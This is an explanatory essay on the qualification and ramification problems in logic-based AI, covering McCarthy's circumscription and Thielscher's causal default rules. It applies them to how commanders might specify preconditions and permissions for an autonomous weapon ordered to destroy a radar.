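# The qualification and ramification problems, and what they mean for the rules autonomous weapons must follow

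## How actions and rules of engagement are described to a machine

The qualification problem and the ramification problem are two difficulties in describing an action to a machine. The qualification problem is that no practical list of preconditions covers everything that can stop an action from succeeding. Pressing a switch turns on a lamp unless the bulb has burned out, someone has pulled the plug, the power has failed, or something else has gone wrong. The ramification problem is that an action's indirect effects are too many, and too dependent on circumstances, for anyone to write them all into its description. The direct effect of pressing the switch is that the switch moves, but the light may also wake a child who is asleep in the room.

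Both problems come from logic-based AI, a branch of the field in which programmers write knowledge as logical statements and a program draws conclusions from them. The American computer scientist John McCarthy began this work in the late 1950s. Armed forces have a similar task when they prepare an autonomous weapon, because they must specify in advance when it may fire and foresee what else the attack will do. The logicians' results apply to this task to the extent that a rule for using force resembles a logical description of an action.

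### States, actions and constraints

*Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) illustrates the logic with a small electric circuit. It has a battery, two switches and a light bulb, wired so that the bulb is lit exactly when both switches are closed. The circuit has three fluents, or properties that can change over time: sw1 ("switch 1 is closed"), sw2 ("switch 2 is closed") and light ("the light is on"). The sign ¬ means "not".

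A state is a complete description of the modeled part of the world at one moment, so it gives every fluent a value. With three fluents there are eight possible combinations. The one in which the first switch is open, the second is closed and the light is off looks like this:

S = {¬sw1, sw2, ¬light}

"Complete" here means complete with respect to the fluents the designer chose. The battery's remaining charge is not one of them, so the model cannot represent the battery running down.

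An action law describes what an action does. It has a condition, the name of the action, and a direct effect. The law for closing the first switch is:

⟨ {¬sw1}, toggle1, {sw1} ⟩

If switch 1 is open, toggling it closes it. A second law covers the opposite case, in which the switch starts closed and ends open. Thielscher requires the condition and the effect of a law to mention the same fluents, which makes the next state easy to compute. The program removes the condition C from the current state S and adds the effect E:

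next state = (S \ C) ∪ E

Applied to the state above, this takes out ¬sw1 and puts in sw1, and the result is {sw1, sw2, ¬light}.

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. It finds the laws whose conditions hold in the current state, works out the state each would produce, and repeats the process from there until it reaches a state in which the goal is true. If none of the conditions in an action's laws hold, the planner treats the action as unavailable. The condition therefore serves as a precondition, something that must be true for the action to be possible or to have its usual effect.

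The format can also handle uncertain outcomes if the designer has thought of them. Thielscher gives the example of spinning the cylinder of a loaded gun. One law leaves everything as it was and another changes "loaded" to "not loaded". Since both apply, the planner has to allow for either result.

There is something wrong with the state that the circuit calculation produced. Both switches are closed and the light is off, which cannot happen in a circuit wired this way. To rule such cases out, the designer adds a state constraint, a statement that must hold in every possible state (Thielscher's own term is "domain constraint"):

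sw1 ∧ sw2 ≡ light

The light is on if and only if switch 1 and switch 2 are both closed. Four of the eight combinations of switch and light states satisfy this constraint, and the computed state is not one of them. The action law covered only the direct effect, the movement of the switch. The light coming on is an indirect effect, or ramification, which the program still has to derive.

### The frame problem

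The calculation also correctly left the second switch closed. Nobody had to write that toggling one switch leaves the other alone, because the program changes only what the law mentions and carries the rest forward. In ordinary logic, the statement that toggling closes switch 1 implies nothing about switch 2, so the designer has to add another statement to fix its value. A domain with 50 actions and 100 fluents would need close to 5,000 of these statements, nearly all about fluents that do not change. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. In the narrow sense, it is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The usual answer is some form of what Thielscher calls the law of persistence, the assumption that whatever an action does not affect stays as it was. Logicians have several workable versions of it. But persistence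 also kept the light off in the circuit when it should have come on, so any version has to allow for indirect effects.

Philosophers took up the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how a reasoner tells which of the many things it knows are relevant to what it is about to do. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery but fails to work out that the bomb, which is on the same wagon, will come too. Its designers build a second robot that considers the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still reasoning, just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the color of the walls. A law of persistence does not help the second robot, because the law operates only on fluents that a designer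 has already judged worth including. The broad frame problem is how to make that judgment quickly in a situation that nobody has sorted beforehand.

The qualification problem concerns the condition in an action law, or what must be true for the action to work at all. The ramification problem concerns the effect, specifically what else changes when the action works.

### Rules of engagement and mission rules

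Rules of engagement are orders from governments and senior commanders that set out when, where, how and against whom their forces may use force. They reach units in many forms, from standing instructions to paragraphs in the order for a single operation. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, which the International Institute of Humanitarian Law published in 2009, is a public guide to drafting them and includes a menu of sample rules that planners can adapt. The United States has standing rules, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 and which are public in part. Most rules used in operations are secret, because an enemy who knew exactly when a force would hold its fire could take advantage of it. Outsiders therefore have to reason from handbooks, older releases and general policy.

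Rules of engagement are subordinate to the law of armed conflict, the body of treaty and customary law that protects civilians and limits the means of fighting. Commanders cannot use the rules to authorize anything the law forbids, but they often use them to add restrictions. For example, the law may allow an army to destroy a bridge that the enemy is using, but its headquarters may put the bridge off limits because its own troops will need it next week or because an allied government objects. Officers further down the chain of command can normally tighten the rules they receive, but need permission from above to loosen them.

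American policy applies the same hierarchy to autonomous weapons. The main document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. Once the weapon is on its way, these people can meet that duty only through what they decided beforehand and whatever control they still have.

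Many of the decisions made beforehand become mission rules, the limits that a commander or operator sets on one operation's area, time window, types of target and conditions for stopping. Rules of engagement may cover a whole force for months, while mission rules cover one flight and can contain numbers and map coordinates that a computer can check. Brennan Deveraux's US Army War College monograph, *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), treats mission rules as very important. In Deveraux's view, humans always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them their missions and choose when and where to use them. A weapon's independence after launch depends on parameters and restrictions that its operator has set. Deveraux also thinks that most restrictions have to fit the particular operation, since broad limits would make the weapons hard to use, and proposes a checklist that would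 make units work out the restrictions each time.

This is a fair correction to the habit of looking only at the last seconds before a strike, and it also makes the written restrictions more important. If human control consists largely in what people specify before launch, it can be no better than their specification, and nobody has exercised any judgment about circumstances they didn't think to include.

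### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." The classification depends on what the human still has to do after switching the weapon on. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, so a missile that steers itself toward a ship picked out by an officer is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. The directive does not cover some weapons and capabilities, including mines and cyber capabilities.

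This is only the US definition. International forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which prepares briefings for members of the US Congress. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes extending the definition to software that picks targets and directs other weapons, on the ground that such software selects and engages targets in the sense the directive describes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors a more modest update. They disagree about which part of a larger system counts as the weapon, but on both views the central feature is a period in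 which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a person's approval.

### An order to destroy a radar

Suppose a commander orders an unmanned aircraft to destroy a truck-mounted radar inside a marked area within a two-hour window. The operator gives the aircraft a description of the type of radar, the boundaries of the area and the start and end times, but does not specify a particular truck. The aircraft has to search for a matching radar, determine when it has found one and attack it, so it is an autonomous weapon under the directive.

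Four fluents are enough for a first version of the order. Let in-area mean that the truck is inside the marked area, in-window that the two hours are running, missile-aboard that the aircraft still has its missile, and radar-working that the radar functions. As a condition, an action and an effect, the order becomes:

⟨ {in-area, in-window, missile-aboard, radar-working}, strike, {in-area, in-window, ¬missile-aboard, ¬radar-working} ⟩

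The first two fluents are repeated in the effect only because Thielscher's format requires the condition and the effect to contain the same fluents. If the aircraft finds the truck inside the area after 40 minutes, all four parts of the condition hold, the law applies, and in the next state the missile is gone and the radar no longer works. Launch, flight and impact count as one step here. Thielscher suggests, as an informal guide, that a single step should cover everything that happens until someone, possibly the reasoning program itself, can act again. If the aircraft could divert its missile in flight, the designer would have reason to split the strike into two steps.

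The condition runs together two different sorts of requirement. Without a missile aboard, the strike cannot happen. Without in-area it can happen perfectly well: a missile fired at a truck 300 meters beyond the boundary will destroy it just as thoroughly, and the only thing wrong is that the commander did not allow it. The law as written hides this difference. Once the truck crosses the line the law no longer applies, and the planner has no prediction at all for what a strike would do. It is more accurate to keep the physics in the action law and put the permission in a separate test:

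⟨ {missile-aboard, radar-working}, strike, {¬missile-aboard, ¬radar-working} ⟩

permitted(strike) only if in-area ∧ in-window

The test uses "only if" rather than "if" because being inside the area and the window does not by itself make a truck a lawful target. The rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict add other requirements.

"Success" for a weapon can mean that the strike had its intended effect or that the rules permitted it, and a strike can meet one condition without meeting the other.

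| | The rules permitted the strike | The rules did not permit the strike |
|---|---|---|
| The radar is destroyed | The missile hits the truck inside the area after 40 minutes | The missile hits the truck 300 meters outside the area |
| The radar still works | The aircraft fires in time and in the right place, but the warhead fails to explode | The aircraft fires ten minutes after the window has closed, and misses |

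The table doesn't cover an aircraft that finds nothing it may attack, circles for two hours and flies home. The aircraft has broken no rule, and the radar is still working.

People also need different evidence to judge whether a strike had its effect and whether the rules permitted it. To judge the effect, they check the radar afterward, though a radar that has stopped transmitting may be wrecked or its crew may have switched it off. To judge whether the rules permitted the strike, they need to know the time of launch, where the truck was at that moment, the other circumstances around it, and what the rules required in those circumstances. They can learn very little of this from a photograph of a burned-out truck.

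## Why no finite list of preconditions is complete

According to the law for the radar strike, an aircraft that has its missile will always knock out a working radar. A dud warhead would make that prediction false, so the designer has to add a condition about the warhead, but the longer list is still incomplete.

| Condition on the list | What can still save the radar |
|---|---|
| The aircraft has its missile and the radar works | The warhead is a dud |
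| The warhead works | The rocket motor does not light |
| The motor works | Ice covers the missile's sensor |
| The sensor is clear | A grain silo stands between the missile and the truck |
| Nothing stands in the way | The truck drives into a tunnel while the missile is in flight |
| The truck stays in the open | A large bird hits one of the missile's fins |

The designer could add a condition about birds, but anyone could easily think of another. Some of the listed conditions also have exceptions. For example, ice on the sensor does no harm if the missile has a heater, unless the heater is broken.

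### The rowboat and the inventive dunce

McCarthy met a version of this objection as early as 1958, when he presented a plan for a program that would use logic to work out how to get from a desk to an airport. In the published *Discussion of the Paper*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the answer depended on thousands of other things, such as the distance to the airport, the speed of the car, when the traveler had to be there and whether a taxi would be cheaper. McCarthy agreed that a practical version would have to be more complex, but he thought the simple version already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make the extra complexity easy to add.

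McCarthy named the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) and illustrated it with a boat. Under a simple rule, if a boat is at one point on the shore, some things enter it, someone propels it to another point and the things get out, then they will be at the second point. McCarthy considers this rule too rigid to be true, because a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. If the designer rules out those cases, a critic can ask for another condition, such as that no passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

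McCarthy illustrated the point in *Circumscription* (1980) with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. McCarthy imagines posing the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. After the questioner excludes bridges, this "inventive dunce" proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the other passengers hang onto the outside of the boat. When the questioner gives up and tells him the expected solution, which takes 11 crossings, he objects that the boat may leak or lack oars, and then that a sea monster may swallow it.

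The dunce exploits two different gaps in the puzzle. Bridges and helicopters are other ways to cross, which the puzzle's author forgot to exclude. Leaks and sea monsters are qualifications, because they stop the boat from getting across. A plan may still work if the planner overlooked a bridge, but not if it overlooked a leak.

The best-known example in the field is a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), credit it to McCarthy and mention other requirements, such as gas in the tank, a connected battery and intact wiring. Tenenberg and Weber, in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* (1992), trace it to McCarthy's 1977 paper, although the passage on the problem there has only the boats and the hawk.

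### The argument, premise by premise

These examples all support the same argument, which has three premises:

1. A rule that guarantees an action's success must exclude everything that could defeat the action.
2. Whatever conditions someone writes down for an everyday action, someone else can describe a circumstance that meets all of them and still defeats it.
3. A reasoner may rely on the rule only after establishing that every condition in it holds.

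If all three are true, a designer must choose between a short rule that is sometimes false and a long rule that nobody can use.

The premise about guarantees is hard to dispute, because a single counterexample makes a universal statement false. A rule can avoid this problem only by giving up the guarantee and stating what normally or usually happens.

The premise that someone can always find another obstacle is less obvious. McCarthy gives examples but no proof, and a designer could try to cover every obstacle with broader conditions. "The boat stays afloat" covers leaks, sea monsters and anything else that might sink it. Adding "someone propels it to the far bank" and "the passengers stay aboard" gives a short, very nearly complete list. But nobody can verify these conditions before setting off, because they describe the crossing itself. "The missile reaches the radar and explodes" has the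 same defect. Greater detail doesn't help much either. Ginsberg and Smith consider describing movements in terms of forces and accelerations, but they warn that this can make the description enormously more complex and that similar problems may reappear at the finer level. The premise remains unproved, but it seems safe to say that, for actions in the open world, no list of conditions that someone can check beforehand is complete.

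The remaining premise, that a reasoner must establish every condition before acting, is one people reject whenever they start a car without checking the tailpipe. McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, observes that wearing clothes is a precondition for airline travel, yet travel agents don't remind customers of it. A reasoner that insisted on checking everything would hardly ever act. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, found that they sometimes make a milder form of this mistake, adding preconditions of their own and ruling out possible actions. McCarthy gives up the premise and proposes letting a program assume that an obstacle is absent until there is some reason to think otherwise.

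### Infinite, too long to write, or too slow to check

Discussions of the qualification problem often conflate three claims: that the list of preconditions is infinite, that it is finite but too long to write, and that someone could write it but nobody could check it in time.

In *Circumscription and philosophy*, an unpublished draft, McCarthy (1979) wrote that a full statement of the conditions for success seemed to need "an infinite amount of detail." In the paper he published the next year, he changed this to "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications."

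The published wording is easier to defend than the stronger claim. A hull can leak at infinitely many points, but "the hull has a leak" covers them all. A program with a fixed, finite set of fluents can distinguish only finitely many states, so any list it needs is also finite. The stronger claim holds only for conditions that the program has no fluents to express. A planner with no fluent for birds cannot include a bird strike in its list, however long the list is. Ginsberg and Smith treat this as a separate problem from writing the list and checking it, and leave it unsolved.

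The list is hard to write because the conditions interact. Ginsberg and Smith start with the rule that a robot cannot move a block to a place that another block occupies. If a rod joins the two blocks, the rule is wrong, because the second block moves out of the way as the first one arrives. But the move still fails if a third block stands where the second one has to go. Each complication needs a clause that takes account of the earlier ones, and Ginsberg and Smith calculate that the number of clauses can grow exponentially as the domain becomes more complex. For example, 20 yes-or-no circumstances have more than a million combinations.

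A list of manageable length may still take too long to check. If the aircraft needed two seconds for each of 500 conditions, the check would take almost 17 minutes, and the truck might have left by then. Faster computers would shorten the delay, except for conditions that someone has to check in person.

Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem* (2001), points out that a condition can also change after it has been checked. The tailpipe could become clogged while a driver who has just inspected it walks to the front door, sits down and turns the key. How much this matters depends on how quickly the condition can change. A battery that worked a minute ago almost certainly still works, while a truck that was in the open a minute ago may now be in a tunnel. Some of the conditions for the strike have to hold until the missile arrives, so no check before launch can guarantee them.

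### Impossible actions, missing effects and accidents

Obstacles also differ in what happens when the reasoner acts anyway. Thielscher adopts a distinction between strong and weak qualifications. A strong qualification makes the action physically impossible, as when a robot tries to lift a block that someone has glued to the table. With a weak qualification, the action takes place but has a different effect than usual. For example, the robot lifts a slippery block, which slips out of its gripper onto the table.

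In a formal description, strong qualifications go into the test of whether the action is possible, and weak ones go into the rule that gives its effects. If the missile jams on its rail, the strike has a strong qualification. Nothing leaves the aircraft, and the planner can try something else. If ice on the sensor sends the missile into a field, the qualification is weak. The missile explodes somewhere nobody planned, and the radar still works. With weapons, weak qualifications are therefore usually more dangerous, although both kinds count equally as failures to destroy the radar.

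Thielscher calls a failure that does not normally recur an "accident." Ordinary qualifications persist, so a slippery block stays slippery until something changes it. But a robot may also drop a good block once. Thielscher's robot first assumes an accident and tries again. If it drops the same block a second time, it concludes that something is wrong with the block.

This policy is sensible for toy blocks, but a second missile costs much more than a second attempt at lifting a block, and it can itself cause harm. The policy also works only if the cause of the first failure doesn't persist. If the radar's crew is jamming the missile's sensor, an aircraft that treats the first miss as an accident will waste another missile before it concludes that the miss had a lasting cause.

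### What "unless something prevents it" adds

Instead of a longer list, McCarthy proposes a rule with an open exception: a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. Taken literally, this rule seems empty. McCarthy concedes that, as a bare statement of fact, it amounts to saying that a tool works for its intended purpose unless it doesn't.

He answers that the rule still suggests a plan. Someone who wants to cross a river and knows the rule will think of using the boat, then look for anything that might stop it from working. Without the rule, they would have no reason to consider a boat rather than a piano, even though it is equally true that a piano will carry people across a river unless something prevents it. The rule is useful because it pairs a tool with a purpose, and the open exception lets a designer state that pairing without claiming that it always holds.

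The clause also lets the designer add information later without rewriting the rule about boats. If the program learns that the boat has a leak, the designer only needs to add a statement that leaks prevent crossing. McCarthy acknowledges that this approach makes "something wrong with the boat" an object in the theory, which some philosophers may dislike. Treating it as an object lets the program represent thoughts such as "besides the leak, there is something else wrong with the boat."

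This defense explains how the clause helps someone find a plan, but not when to carry it out. McCarthy had already noted in 1977 that a reasoner still needs some way to prove, or at least conjecture, that nothing prevents the use of the boat. He designed circumscription to provide one. It is a formal rule for assuming that the only exceptions are those the known facts require.

### Whether probabilities are enough

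One could object that this machinery is unnecessary. Hawks rarely hit exhaust stacks, so a program could give each obstacle a low probability and go ahead when the total risk is small enough.

McCarthy replies that the missionaries' situation as a whole has no meaningful probability, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. He also argues that people think of the normal case, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they consider such possibilities. Somebody has to think of a sea monster before giving it a probability, so using probabilities doesn't remove the original difficulty that nobody can think of everything.

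The reply about the puzzle is weak outside puzzles, because cars and missiles have track records. The reply about unconsidered possibilities works against anyone who wants to assign a probability to each obstacle, but Tenenberg and Weber have a better version of the objection that needs no list of obstacles. A driver can know that a car starts 95 percent of the time without being able to name any part of its engine. All the causes that can stop it, including potatoes and causes nobody has thought of, then account for the other 5 percent.

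Further knowledge then refines the estimate. In Tenenberg and Weber's example, the car starts 70 percent of the time in cold weather, but 90 percent of the time in cold weather with extra-strength antifreeze. Exceptions to exceptions need no special treatment, since each one narrows the set of past cases used for the estimate. The method also accounts for accumulating risk. If the starts are independent, the chance of three successful starts in a row is about 86 percent, whereas a program that assumes success each time will predict that the car never fails.

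This version defeats McCarthy's 1980 reply for actions that people have tried many times in similar conditions. Its weakness is that it depends on which past cases count as similar, which statisticians call the reference class problem. Tenenberg and Weber prefer the narrowest class that fits the case, unless the evidence for it is vaguer than the evidence for a broader one. Suppose a missile has hit its target in 95 to 97 percent of trials, and the radar's crew then switches on a jammer that no one has seen before. The narrowest class is trials against this jammer, but there are none, so the success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Because that range is vaguer, the program would go back to the old figure of 95 to 97 percent, even though the new jammer is a strong reason to doubt it.

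McCarthy later argued that probabilities can work well once someone has fixed the set of possibilities, but that human-level reasoning also has to cope when nobody has. Success rates are therefore a good guide to how far to trust a familiar action in familiar conditions, but a person or another method still has to notice when the conditions are no longer familiar.

### When a finite list is complete

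A finite list of preconditions can be complete when formal rules define the action. In chess, a player may castle if neither the king nor the rook involved has moved, no piece stands between them, and the king is not in check and does not cross or land on a square that the opponent attacks. Knocking over the board would interrupt the game, but it would not make the move illegal. The list does not cover the physical act of moving the pieces. A robot arm can drop the king, and as with rowing a boat, no finite list includes every condition for success.

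The missionaries puzzle also has a closed form. The computer scientist Saul Amarel described each state by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 3, 3, 1 and ends at 0, 0, 0, and there are only 32 possible combinations, none of which represents a leak or a bridge. McCarthy thinks it would be cheating to write into the puzzle that nothing can go wrong with the boat, and he suspects that the only wording without loopholes would amount to Amarel's numbers spelled out in English. That wording would rule out the dunce's objections because it would no longer describe a real river crossing.

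McCarthy, in *Draft Information in Artificial Intelligence* (2006), calls such settings bounded, meaning that a person decides beforehand which phenomena to take into account. One of his examples is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that reasoned about diseases, symptoms and drugs. It could not represent other patients or events over time, so a doctor could not record that the last patient with the same symptoms had died. The list of conditions in such a program can cover everything the program can represent and still omit something that kills a patient.

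Designers can sometimes arrange the environment to fit the model. Thielscher gives the example of Shakey, an early robot that planned its own movements and pushed blocks around. It succeeded partly because it worked in a specially arranged environment where nothing unexpected could disturb it. Factories and test ranges are similarly controlled, so a list of conditions that holds on a test range may fail as soon as the weapon leaves it.

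Nothing in a closed model shows that something has been left out. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from how fast it was losing heat. His first estimate was 98 million years, which he later reduced to between 20 and 40 million. As McCarthy tells the story, the calculations were correct, but Kelvin had assumed that the heat sources he knew about were the only ones. Henri Becquerel did not discover radioactivity, which keeps the Earth hot, until 1896.

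The order to destroy the radar has both closed and open conditions. The commander sets the limits of the marked area and the two-hour period, so four coordinates and two times can define these closed conditions completely, much as the rules of chess define castling. Whether the warhead will explode is an open condition, because no one's decision can settle it. Even applying the closed conditions depends on the aircraft's measurement of the truck's position, which can go wrong in ways no one has listed.

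## Assuming an action will succeed unless something prevents it

The main answer to the qualification problem is to have a program assume by default that an action will succeed, and withdraw that conclusion if it receives information to the contrary. People do much the same when they assume a boat is sound and change their minds if they see water in the bottom.

### Why ordinary logic cannot withdraw a conclusion

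In ordinary logic, a statement that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and McCarthy gives two short arguments for it. The first is that a proof uses only certain premises, so it is still a proof after someone adds more. The second relies on models. A model is a way the world could be that makes all the given facts true, and a statement follows from the facts if it holds in every model. Extra facts can rule out models but cannot create new ones, so a statement that held in every model before still holds in all that remain.

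A program limited to ordinary logic cannot assume that a boat is sound and later withdraw that assumption. If it has concluded that the boat will get across and is then given the fact that the boat sank, it keeps both statements. These contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything can be derived from a contradiction. The program needs nonmonotonic reasoning, in which adding facts can reduce what follows.

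### Circumscription and minimal models

McCarthy's proposal is circumscription. Given some facts A that mention a property P, a program may conjecture that the only things with the property are those that must have it if A is true. As a formula:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here A(Φ) is A with Φ written in place of P, and Φ can be any property that the language can express. If Φ fits the facts as well as P does, and everything with Φ also has P, then the formula implies that everything with P has Φ. The two properties therefore coincide, so no property narrower than P fits the facts.

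A model is minimal in P if no other model differs from it only by making P false of some of the things it was true of. The program accepts what is true in every minimal model. If the facts say that A, B and C are blocks, some models have more blocks, but the minimal ones have only those three, so the program concludes that there are no others. If someone then adds that D is a block, this conclusion no longer follows.

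A set of facts can have several minimal models. If the only given fact is that A or B is a block, A is the only block in one minimal model and B is the only block in another. Neither set of blocks contains the other, so circumscription doesn't favor either model. The program can conclude that one of the two is the only block, but not which one.

### An abnormality condition for moving a block

To apply this to the qualification problem, the designer chooses "is abnormal" as the property to minimize. Thielscher shows how in the blocks world, a standard test case in which a robot moves toy blocks around on a table. The idealized rule for moving a block is:

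Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s) ≡ u ≠ w ∧ v ≠ w ∧ Clear(u, s) ∧ On(u, v, s) ∧ Clear(w, s)

Under this rule, robot r can move block u from v to w in situation s when the block and its destination are different things, the destination differs from the starting place, the block is at the starting place, and nothing obstructs the block or the destination. A situation is a point in a sequence of actions. S0 is the start, and S1 is the situation after the first action.

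This rule is false of real blocks and real robots. Thielscher's robot, Robbie, tries to put one unobstructed block on another and fails, perhaps because the block is stuck or the gripper has jammed. Adding this observation to the rule produces a contradiction. Thielscher therefore adds two conditions to the end of the rule:

∧ ¬Ab(Movable(u), s) ∧ ¬Ab(Functioning(Gripper-of(r)), s)

Ab stands for "abnormal." The added conditions are that nothing unusual stops the block from moving and that nothing unusual is wrong with the gripper. Neither condition lists possible causes, so the one about the block covers glue, a nail and a strong magnet.

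The program then circumscribes Ab, which keeps the exceptions to a minimum. In McCarthy's 1980 version, all other properties stay fixed while the program minimizes the exceptions. Thielscher uses a later version in which they may vary, so removing an exception can make an impossible move possible. If the program's only facts are that block A is on the table and that nothing is on top of A or B, the minimal models contain no exceptions, which implies that the robot can move A onto B.

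As with leaks in the boat, each new obstacle needs only a statement of its own. The one for glue looks like this:

GluedToTable(x, s) → Ab(Movable(x), s)

After this addition, it still follows by default that the robot can move A. Once the program includes the fact that there is glue under A, that conclusion no longer follows, and no contradiction arises.

### The robot that glues down a block

The method fails when the normal effect of one action is an obstacle to another. Thielscher credits Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, with identifying this defect. In Thielscher's example, the robot can glue block A to the table if it has glue, A is on the table with nothing on top of it, and nothing is abnormal about the block, the gripper or the glue. Afterward, A is stuck to the table.

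At the start, the ordinary conditions for gluing A down and for moving A onto B both hold, and there is no sign that either action would fail. One would expect the robot to be able to do either, but to be unable to move A once it is glued down.

These conclusions do not follow, because the theory has no model without exceptions. If nothing is abnormal at the start, the gluing succeeds, A is stuck, and the statement about glue makes A abnormal in S1. Every model therefore needs an exception somewhere, and there are four places to put it:

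| The only exception | Can the robot move A at the start? | Can it glue A at the start? | Can it move A after trying to glue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is immovable after the gluing (intended) | Yes | Yes | No |
| A is immovable at the start | No | No | Possibly |
| The gripper is faulty at the start | No | No | Possibly |
| The glue is unusable at the start | Yes | No | Possibly |

The entries say "possibly" because the theory leaves open what the world is like after a failed attempt at gluing.

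The models with an exception at the start are anomalous models. In each of them, something goes wrong for no reason and the gluing fails, so the exception that the glue would have produced never arises. Circumscription cannot rule them out, because it only checks whether one set of exceptions contains another, and none of these sets contains another. Counting exceptions would not help, since each model has one. The program may accept only what holds in all four minimal models, and the table shows that each action is impossible in at least one of them, so the program cannot plan anything.

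A year before Lifschitz's paper, Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, described a similar failure, which logicians call the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. By default, facts persist, so the person stays alive and the gun stays loaded unless something abnormal happens. The intended model has one exception, the person's death from the shot. But another minimal model, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives, also has only one exception. Hanks and McDermott found the same difficulty in all three nonmonotonic logics they considered, including circumscription.

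### Assuming away only exceptions without a cause

People reject the anomalous models at once because nothing in the story could have broken the gripper or spoiled the glue. But a block that won't move is hardly abnormal when someone has glued it down.

Lifschitz's remedy was to state explicitly which actions cause which changes and which facts each action requires, and to circumscribe only these general statements. Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, note that this gave the right answers where McCarthy's approach had failed, but that it did not allow side effects. In Thielscher's example, the block's immovability is a side effect, because the direct effect of gluing is only that the block is stuck to the table.

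Thielscher keeps side effects but has the program assume that no abnormality occurs without a cause, instead of assuming that there are as few abnormalities as possible. He turns each abnormality into a fluent and labels it with its cause. For example, he uses a causal law, a one-way statement that one fact brings about another, to specify that sticking a block to the table makes it immovable, with the glue as the labelled cause. Like other fluents, an abnormality persists until something changes it.

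The assumptions are written in default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A default rule has the form "if you believe α, and β is consistent with what you believe, conclude γ." Applying as many of these rules as possible produces an extension, a coherent set of beliefs that respects every rule. Rules that conflict can produce more than one extension. In an example from Hanks and McDermott, Quakers are pacifists by default, Republicans are non-pacifists by default, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. He is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. A cautious program accepts only what holds in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

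Default logic alone does not remove the anomaly, as the shooting example shows. Thielscher removes it by limiting what the default rules cover. His rules let the robot assume, when consistent with the facts, that nothing is abnormal at the start and that no outside influence makes anything abnormal later. They do not cover abnormalities that the robot's own actions cause.

With these rules, the glue example comes out as follows:

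1. Nothing suggests an abnormality at the start, so the program assumes that the block, the gripper and the glue are all in order.
2. The robot can therefore move A, and it can also glue A to the table.
3. If it glues A, the direct effect is that A is stuck to the table.
4. By the causal law, A becomes immovable.
5. The robot can no longer move A onto B.

The last two steps violate none of the default rules. All the rules can apply together, so there is only one extension, and it contains the conclusions people expect. Assuming that the gripper is faulty would violate a default rule unnecessarily. The repair requires a working account of indirect effects, because the program must derive the block's immovability from the glue. Thielscher's solution to the qualification problem therefore depends on a solution to the ramification problem.

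An older proposal by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham also gets the glue example right. It assumes that exceptions occur as late as possible, because causes normally come before their effects. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, objects that this fails when an outcome is uncertain. In his example, someone parks a car in a neighborhood where a vandal sometimes stuffs potatoes into tailpipes. A method that dismisses every obstacle it cannot prove will conclude that the car will start. Thielscher's program draws no conclusion either way, because a potato in the tailpipe would have a cause. Similarly, if the robot leaves its glue open to the air, which may dry it out, the program stops assuming that the glue will work. This is valuable in a weapon, but it helps only with uncertainties that the designer knows about and has described.

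### Explaining an unexpected failure

The same default rules also help explain failures. Suppose the robot tries to move A onto B at the start and fails, although nothing is on top of either block. The program must give up some of its assumptions, but it gives up as few as it can. This leaves one extension in which the block is immovable and another in which the gripper is faulty, so the program concludes that exactly one of these faults caused the failure.

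This may not be enough to decide what to do next. A robot with a stuck block can pick up a different block, while a robot with a broken gripper needs a repair. Thielscher therefore lets the designer rank the default rules. Toy blocks are made to be movable, so the designer can rank a faulty gripper as more likely than a stuck block, and the program will then infer that the gripper is faulty.

Ranking the rules one by one cannot express the policy of trying again once before concluding that the block is slippery. The policy assumes that one accidental drop is more likely than a slippery block but that two in a row are less likely, so the rank of "no accident" would have to depend on how many accidents there have been. Thielscher instead ranks sets of rules, so that the program readily gives up one "no accident" assumption but gives up two only as a last resort.

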